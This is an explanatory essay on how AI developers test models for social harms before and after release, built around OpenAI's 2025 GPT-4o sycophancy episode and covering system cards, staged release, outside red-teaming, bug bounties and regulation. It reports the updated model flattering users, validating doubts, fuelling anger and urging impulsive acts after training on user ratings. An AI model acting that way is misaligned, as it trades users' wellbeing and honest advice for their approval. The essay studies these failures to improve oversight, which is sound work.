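OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate, which went through several kinds of review.

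| Review step | What OpenAI examined | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
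| Tests for severe risks, and red-teaming | Frontier models; red-teaming also covered risky new kinds of product | OpenAI doesn't mention any for this update |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the new version |

Only OpenAI's safety evaluations had clear power to block a launch. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have red-teamed the update at all. A red team that played malicious users would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the people at risk were ordinary users who wanted encouragement.

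The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's rules. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable than is good for them.

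The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing this because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it checked whether the model pleased users, which OpenAI had partly trained it to do.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of an update to the model. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and didn't yet include the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks, and it decided to launch the update.

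The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

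### Detecting, measuring and acting

A company can miss a harm because none of its testers recognises it. It can know about a harm but not measure it, so nobody can tell whether a new model makes it worse. Or it can be warned about a harm and not act. Critics of closed red-teaming mostly write about the first failure, and the usual remedy is to bring in different testers, which would do little at a company whose managers overrule the testers it already has.

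OpenAI's testers noticed a change in the model but didn't identify it as sycophancy. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for the model well. Someone from outside might have identified the problem, such as a psychologist who had seen patients make bad decisions after too much reassurance.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy at all, and this failure is the hardest to excuse. The company already knew that sycophancy was a risk, and its published rules discouraged it. A basic test would have taken little effort. Staff could have given the old and new versions a few hundred foolish plans, such as quitting a job to sell a product nobody wants, and counted how often each version approved. Cheng and colleagues later used a similar method to compare 11 models with people.

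OpenAI rightly calls the launch "the wrong call". It is less clear whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers have doubts about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would have doubts about 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. The chance that an update they doubted had a serious flaw would then be 40 in 230, or about 17%.

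Good ratings should hardly reduce that figure if users reward the suspected flaw, because a sycophantic update would get good ratings too. A 17% chance justifies spending a few days asking the testers what bothers them and turning their answers into a test, but it doesn't justify cancelling an update. OpenAI saw its options as launching or withholding the update, and didn't mention a short delay in its account.

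### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to review a model's behaviour formally before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block the launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to spot checks and explain the known limitations of even minor updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before its launch.

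OpenAI's promise to block launches is the most important, because it lets staff object to a model without quantitative evidence. But OpenAI didn't say who would weigh their objections or how serious an objection would have to be to block a launch.

The company is much more specific about catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. This version dates from April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

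OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The framework's formal risk areas are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

For Imagen 4, a 2025 image generator, Google had specialised teams outside the development group write and run tests on child safety and on how the model represents people. This separation makes it easier for testers to report problems. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, a Responsibility and Safety Council also reviews models before launch. However, both this council and OpenAI's advisory group belong to the companies that want to launch the products.

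The most recent reforms deal mainly with dangers other than social harms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, when the company tests its alignment, and another before public release, when it concentrates on protection against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants these eventually to become full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. Nobody has proposed that a company write a safety case to show that its chatbot won't make people lonelier, though the format would suit that question quite well.

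### Tests for social harms in current system cards

The companies test for some social harms more seriously than they did in April 2025. OpenAI included sycophancy tests in its system card for GPT-5 that August, and it created new tests of emotional reliance and mental health for an update released in October.

These tests had become more realistic by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, since followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes long conversations in which a simulated user reacts to the model and tries to draw out bad replies about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six kinds of harm, including emotional reliance and eating disorders, and set stricter limits than for adults. For example, the model must not present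 itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships.

The main score for the simulated conversations is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. This improves on OpenAI's standard tests, which look only at the last reply, but a high score can still be misleading. If 98% of replies comply and failures are independent, about 64% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one bad reply. Developers could avoid this by also publishing the share of conversations with any failure.

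Anthropic's standard tests cover users' well-being and "bias and integrity", as well as requests that break its rules. It has also investigated sycophancy, as described in a post on protecting users' well-being and in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the system card, Anthropic includes sycophancy in the alignment assessment, alongside sabotage. That classification could matter a great deal to whether a model is released. OpenAI, for example, requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely, so a harm classed as misalignment is more likely to stop a release than one classed as a matter of tone.

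Google's model cards contain less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) gives automated results for safety and tone as changes from the previous model, and refers readers to an earlier card for the method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same format. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation against a "critical capability level", a formal danger threshold. Of the harms with such a threshold, this one is closest to sycophancy, but Google lists it under misuse, so it concerns people who use the model to manipulate others rather than a chatbot that flatters its own user without anyone intending it.

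| Model | Tests for social harms | How the results relate to release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users; separate tests for under-18s | OpenAI reports improvements but no required score for the simulated conversations; it promised in 2025 that behaviour could block a launch |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Users' well-being, bias and integrity | Anthropic released them despite some worse results on suicide and self-harm |
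| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (2026) | The same standard set | Anthropic released them with mixed results |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Automated tests of safety and tone | Google reports changes from the previous model |

If OpenAI keeps its promise, a bad result on sycophancy or emotional reliance can block a release. It is much less clear how bad the result would have to be.

Anthropic's June release shows that a decline in some safety behaviour doesn't automatically stop a launch. Anthropic reported in the system card that the new models responded worse in some ways when users discussed suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. It dealt with these problems largely by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and planned to address them when training later models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that safety instructions in the website's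 system prompt improved the model's behaviour.

This decision is defensible. A new prompt takes hours, while retraining takes far longer, and the older model might have been worse in other respects. Anthropic also told the public about the decline. But the prompt protects only people who use Anthropic's own site. A start-up that builds a therapy app on the same model writes its own instructions, and its users get the weaker behaviour unless the start-up notices the problem. OpenAI runs its comparable tests without the product's extra safeguards, to check that the model itself meets the company's "safety bar". A developer that sells its model to other companies should test it both with and without those safeguards. If the model is safe only on the developer's website, the developer should withhold it from both the website and other companies.

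### Why "no worse than before" is a weak rule

Developers usually judge a new model against the last one. This makes sense for a harm like flattery, where nobody knows what rate is acceptable but people can agree that it shouldn't rise. However, it also means that a new model can pass with the same faults as the old one.

Small declines can also add up. If a failure rate rises by 10% with each release, and nobody objects because each change is small, the rate will have almost doubled after seven releases. That may not take long, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for four successive Gemini Flash models between May and September 2026. A developer can prevent this drift by comparing each model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

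The burden of proof is a more technical problem. In GPT-6 Astra's tests with images, the score for hate fell slightly, and OpenAI noted that the fall wasn't statistically significant. The fall may well have been due to chance. But a company that blocks a release only when a decline is statistically significant has a reason to run small tests, because they rarely find significant declines.

Suppose the old career-advice chatbot talks down to users in 2% of conversations and the new version in 6%. If the company tested each version in 100 conversations, it would fail to find a significant difference roughly 70% of the time, and could then honestly report no significant change even though the failure rate had tripled.

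Researchers who test drugs have a better rule for such cases, called non-inferiority. The company first chooses the largest increase it could accept, and releases the new version only if the test rules out anything bigger. For an acceptable increase of one percentage point, the number of conversations needed for each version is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the old failure rate, 0.02, and d is the acceptable increase, 0.01. The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of approving a version that is one percentage point worse. The 0.84 gives a version that is as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. The test therefore needs about 2,420 conversations per version, which an automated judge could process in an afternoon. With only 100 conversations, the chatbot would almost certainly not qualify, so the company would have a reason to run a larger test.

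This works only for harms that a company can count. For remarks like the adviser's that the chatbot is "more discouraging somehow", the company could adopt a simpler rule that lets any tester delay the release by three working days, during which somebody has to find out what the remark refers to. If the team then finds nothing, a named manager decides and writes down why. Testers might abuse such a rule, and a company with dozens of them would have to limit how often each could use it. But a three-day delay is a small disruption compared with withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

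### Releasing in stages

Testing before release can't find every problem. OpenAI argued in 2022 that existing benchmarks often didn't reflect the risks it saw in practice, partly because the people who made them had no experience of running models for the public. Staged release, which widens access step by step, can reveal some of the missed problems before everyone is exposed to them.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write fake news, so at first it published only the smallest of four. It released a larger one in May, another in August and the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had already trained their own copy of the largest version and put it online, which shows that a developer can control the pace of a staged release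 only until someone else builds the same thing.

In November 2022, Meta opened a demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, to everyone at once. Users quickly showed that it wrote confident nonsense in the style of a scientific article, and Meta took the demo down after three days. A small group of scientists testing it before release would very likely have found the same problem in an afternoon.

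Developers now have several ways to limit the first group of users:

- In an A/B test, the first users are a random sample who usually don't choose to take part.
- In an opt-in trial such as OpenAI's proposed alpha phase, volunteers ask for early access.
- In a preview, anyone may be able to use the model, but the company describes it as unfinished.
- Some companies start with their own staff. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for an initial period before more employees could use it as a coding agent.
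- A company can also start with its best-paying customers. OpenAI offered its personal agents, called dots, to its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and to $20 subscribers on December 2.

The last approach may have more to do with revenue or computing capacity than with safety. The choice of group also affects which harms can appear. Engineers who use a model to write code will find coding failures, but they are unlikely to turn to it because they feel lonely.

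Each stage of a release also has to last long enough for harms to appear. A first stage limited to one per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would reach 8 million people. If a new model seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, that stage would harm about 80 people a week, compared with 8,000 after a full release. Eighty cases are enough to notice if someone is looking for them. But if the harm takes two months to develop, the company will see no cases in a one-week stage and will expand access with more confidence than it should have.

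OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to a small number of users first, and decided from their ratings to release it to everyone. This limited stage failed because OpenAI measured the wrong thing, which makes GPT-4o an awkward case for supporters of staged release. A company that wants to catch emotional reliance through staged release has to decide beforehand what would stop the expansion, such as a rise in the share of replies that encourage reliance. Otherwise it will probably look at ratings and usage, and a model that makes people dependent may do well on both.

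### Users as testers

Staged release also has an ethical problem, because the first users become testers. A person in an A/B test doesn't know that the chatbot comforting her is a candidate the company may soon withdraw. Kim and colleagues screened their volunteers for signs of trauma, warned them about the material and paid them, but ordinary ChatGPT users in the first 1% of a rollout get none of this.

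Any release exposes somebody first, so once a company has decided to release a model, it is better to expose 1% of users than all of them. But this doesn't excuse leaving users to discover a harm that a test with paid volunteers could have revealed. OpenAI, for example, could have learned that its update praised bad plans without releasing it to the public.

Opt-in trials solve the problem of consent but produce weaker evidence. People who volunteer for an early version tend to be enthusiasts who know what chatbots get wrong. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to sign up, and a child shouldn't be able to. A random sample includes such people in their true proportions, so experimenting on it without consent is troubling. A company could reduce this conflict between consent and evidence by starting with volunteers and paying them to answer questions about both the chatbot and their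 lives. It could move to a random sample only after the model has passed the tests for serious harm, and let people in that sample switch back to the old version.

When a company releases a model as a preview, outsiders also can't tell whether it has finished testing. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" before publishing its model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that the late card, with key safety results missing, suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He acknowledged that Google might instead have finished the tests but withheld the results until the full release. The preview label makes little difference to users, who can get the same bad answer from a preview as from a full release.

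Google has since handled at least one major release differently. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon". Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, the date on its model card. The public therefore had a card when access began, although companies have been publishing less detail about social harms.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

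Courts may soon examine some of these release decisions. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

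Families had already brought similar cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, cites the lawsuit of Matthew and Maria Raine, whose teenage son died by suicide. The Raines argue that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 showed that its testing for the kind of behaviour that can lead to such deaths was badly inadequate.

These are allegations, and a terrible conversation doesn't by itself prove that the company's tests were careless or that the chatbot caused what followed. But lawyers can demand internal documents that no outside researcher could get. These could show whether staff failed to detect a problem, never measured it, or warned managers who launched the product anyway.

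The lawsuits could also make release decisions worse. If a tester's written doubts become the strongest evidence against a company, its lawyers may prefer testers not to write them down. Courts and regulators could counter this by treating a company that never tested for a known harm at least as severely as one that tested, found a problem and misjudged it.

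## Publishing results and allowing outside testing after release

Lawyers may get to read a company's internal documents, but most people who want to judge its testing can either read what the company publishes, usually in a system card, or test the released model themselves.

Suppose the makers of the career-advice chatbot publish one sentence: "We red-teamed the chatbot for educational bias with external experts." A university careers service deciding whether to recommend the chatbot would learn almost nothing from this. Adding that judges found failures in 20% of the tested pairs of conversations would help only a little, because readers still wouldn't know how the testers chose the pairs or that the two panels objected to different things.

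### What a stranger needs to know

A useful account doesn't have to be long:

> We paid twelve careers advisers from three countries by the hour to test the nearly finished chatbot for three weeks. They could send requests by program but couldn't read the model's reasoning. We print their full brief below. They sent 1,600 pairs of English CVs that differed only in the university. The chatbot recommended analyst posts to 50% of graduates of famous universities and 45% of the others. Five recent graduates and five recruiters then separately judged 100 pairs of full conversations. The graduates marked 24 pairs as failures and the recruiters marked 16, including six that the graduates had also marked. We then stopped the chatbot from telling people to "prove themselves" and repeated the 100 pairs, and the graduates marked nine as failures. We have not closed the five-point gap in recommendations.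 We did not test other languages, conversations of more than ten messages, or whether the advice changed where people applied. The advisers may publish their own account.

Published red-teaming results let outsiders see who tested for what, how much access and time they had, how the judges scored the replies, what the testers found and what the company fixed. The company has the strongest reason to leave out what it didn't test, but a careers service considering the chatbot may need that information most. If many of its students will use the chatbot in Hausa and the report lists Hausa as untested, the service knows that nobody has checked how well the results apply to them.

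Publishing the brief does no harm here, because nobody could use it to build a weapon.

### How much developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much detail such accounts contain. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Volunteers with a background in AI research scored the reports on seven subjects, using a scale from 0 to 3:

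- **0:** nothing on the subject, or only a generic reference
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- **2:** a concrete result, with little about how the developer got it
- **3:** enough detail to understand or repeat the test, including its limits

The chatbot makers' single sentence would score 1, the bare figure of 20% would score 2, and the longer account should score 3.

Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because each release report was scored on all seven subjects and got a 0 for any it didn't mention. Third parties weren't penalized this way, because the researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject. The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, since the release reports alone average about 0.56. The published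 figures imply that release reports averaged about 1.7 on the subjects they did mention. More than half of the gap between release reports and third-party evaluations therefore comes from developers leaving subjects out, and the rest comes from developers giving less detail.

The table shows how often release reports left each subject out. It also gives the number of third-party evaluations, counting a study once for each model and subject it covered.

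| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outside evaluations also miss some harms. About half of them concerned sensitive content, which is often visible in a single reply. None covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, because outsiders can't study these unless the company discloses who did the work and on what terms.

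Reporting on bias has become less detailed. Its average score was about 0.9 for models released in 2022 and 2023, 0.6 for those from 2024 and 0.4 for those from the first half of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025 it rose to 1.09, from 0.32 in the second. The third-quarter average covers only 11 models, and it would be the same if four had fully detailed reports and seven had no reporting on bias at all. The earlier decline might partly reflect new companies that never reported much, but established companies also began to disclose less. Meta described its bias tests well for OPT-175B and the first two Llama models, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

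They also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers about their motives. One at a for-profit company said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies concentrate on toxic content because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation. Some reasons were more innocent, such as a lack of staff and good tests. Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, but an employee has little reason to claim falsely that their company plays down bias.

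The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the testing, so a detailed description of a useless benchmark could score 3, and an excellent test that the company kept private would score 0. The study also excluded effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, such as loss of trust. Its searches ended in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the tests of emotional reliance in OpenAI's 2026 system cards.

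### Testing a released model

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps once a model is released by chatting with it, using a program to send it requests or, if the weights are public, studying it on their own machines. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training data.

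These outsiders examine the product people actually use, including its filters and hidden instructions, and they don't need an invitation. But closed products are hard to study rigorously. The company may change or retire the model halfway through a study. When a chatbot doesn't answer, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the question or the website cut off the reply.

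Outsiders also risk being punished for testing. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The rules are meant to stop abuse, but they also bar researchers from checking whether an image generator will draw a racist caricature. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also stop other projects that depend on the same account.

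Even a considerate test can break a company's terms of use. Longpre and Appel (2025) warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms against "automatic data collection" can deter researchers if companies read them broadly. The careers advisers had the company's permission to send 3,200 CVs automatically, but a sociologist who repeated their test after release might not have it.

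These risks affect which harms researchers study and what they tell others. Many wait for someone else to go first or choose milder subjects. Some show their findings only to close contacts because they don't know what they are allowed to publish. Companies' own access programmes don't fully solve this, since researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improves their chances of getting in. Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. The observations are good evidence of how researchers get discouraged, but not of how many studies never happened.

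### The safe-harbour proposal

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise two safe harbours to researchers who test their systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's policy for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

The technical part is harder to implement, because a request for a racist joke looks the same whether or not a researcher typed it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers' accounts beforehand, or that companies could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Approval beforehand would prevent interruptions but might exclude a community group with no links to a university. An appeal would be open to anyone, but the study might have to stop until the company answered.

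The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a bargain in which researchers would have to protect privacy and prevent harm, and companies would have to honour their promise even when the findings made them look bad. A company could still act against someone who sold a working attack and called it research. The objection that criminals would claim to be researchers deserves more weight for tests involving bioweapons, where a single successful answer could be dangerous, than for comparisons of career advice.

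Existing legal protection is designed for computer security. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges against people doing security research in good faith. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, asked the department how this applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives some graduates worse advice hasn't found a security hole, so the policy is less likely to protect her than someone who breaks into the chatbot's server.

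### Who has adopted it

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation in February 2025. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action against researchers, exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and support them if someone else brings a claim over authorised research.

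The announcement doesn't name any adopters. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but adopting the safe harbour is optional for customers. Those that adopt it can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers should check for one before starting work.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to use, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people looking for a reportable vulnerability, and the company expects them to do only the minimum needed to prove it exists. That limit is sensible for a server vulnerability, which a single break-in can prove, but proving a five-point gap in career advice takes hundreds of conversations. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate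 the timing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes a limited safe harbour for outside testing. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access after release. They may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. The protection is for evaluators who study what the EU calls systemic risks, so a sociologist with an ordinary account can't count on it.

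### Somewhere to report a flaw

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still needs somewhere to send a finding, and many companies offer only an email address. If a nurse notices that a health app gives vague answers about a medicine in Hausa, she can write to the app's maker, but the fault may lie in a model that another company built, and rival models may have the same weakness. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers.

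Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, whose affiliations include Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. It has three main parts:

1. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any company policy that it violates. If the flaw is in a model's replies, the report should also estimate how often it occurs.
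2. Developers would offer a proper reporting page, accept anonymous reports, promise a safe harbour, and pay bounties for a wider range of flaws.
3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data providers, model developers and app makers. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and eventually inform the public.

The proposal would let the nurse report once and leave the center to identify the companies responsible. A deadline would also make it harder for a company to suppress her finding.

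The report form suits some social harms better than others. Its estimate of frequency is useful because a single vague answer in Hausa might be due to chance. But its section on violated policies could lead staff who sort reports by the rules broken to give the lowest priority to harms that no rule covers. For example, a company may forbid its chatbot to insult people's education but have no rule against the larger problem of recommending less ambitious jobs to them.

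Google and Microsoft are among the affiliations listed on the proposal, but this doesn't mean that either company has adopted it. OpenAI has adopted a small part of it by paying for reports of some flaws outside conventional security.

### What the bounties pay for

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public, offering rewards for reporting risks that don't qualify as security holes. The program covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of something it won't pay for. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

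A chatbot that reliably told suicidal users to skip medical help might qualify. A five-point gap in career advice or growing dependence on a chatbot probably wouldn't, because there may be no known discrete step that would fix either.

OpenAI has a separate private programme for biological risks. In 2026 it doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. Neither programme lists discrimination, stereotypes or emotional reliance among the things it pays for.

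OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because a bounty works best when staff can quickly agree whether a report is correct, and a company that paid for every offensive reply would receive a huge number of screenshots. But a bounty for social harms could reward evidence of a pattern. The makers of the career-advice chatbot could offer $5,000 to the first person who shows, with at least 500 pairs of realistic CVs and a comparison announced beforehand, that the chatbot recommends better-paid jobs to one group. They could check the evidence by rerunning the pairs.

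### What laws and promises require

Regulation could require companies to evaluate social harms even when doing so doesn't help their sales. Recent laws on the most capable AI models require companies to assess and report some risks, but mostly not social harms. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describe several of the newest duties. The White House accord is not legally binding.

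| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission has had powers to enforce the act on general-purpose models since August; the code is voluntary | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Large-scale harms, including to fundamental rights; the code concentrates on four |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Catastrophic risks |
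| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies signed in September | Internal controls, a safety team, an external auditor and a board committee | Biology, cyberattacks and alignment |

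The EU act has the widest scope. It defines systemic risk to include serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, so discrimination by a very widely used model could qualify. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, is effectively narrower. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories also have to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over which of these they examine closely. Their full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

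California requires something closer to a public account. With each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Bad advice that cost a million graduates $2,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but it wouldn't count because the losses wouldn't come from a single incident.

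The audits in Illinois will help outsiders trust what companies publish about the risks the law covers. But an auditor would mainly check whether a company had kept to its safety framework, so the audits will do little about social harms that the framework doesn't mention.

The White House accord has a similar gap. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the accord's internal controls should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and block cyberattacks. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description in September, when the accord had no deadlines.

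In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to hold a board review by 31 January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The US government has also kept some of its review process confidential. In September 2026, advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his executive order of 2 June (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Without the framework, the public can't tell whether a government review considers social harms.

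New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that makes a career-advice chatbot would have no duties under it. This is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, which small companies are less likely to cause, but a small company's chatbot can still give thousands of people unequal advice. Rules for particular uses of AI could fill this gap. The EU act, for example, has separate requirements for AI that employers use to choose among job applicants, though these may not cover a chatbot that influences which jobs people apply for.
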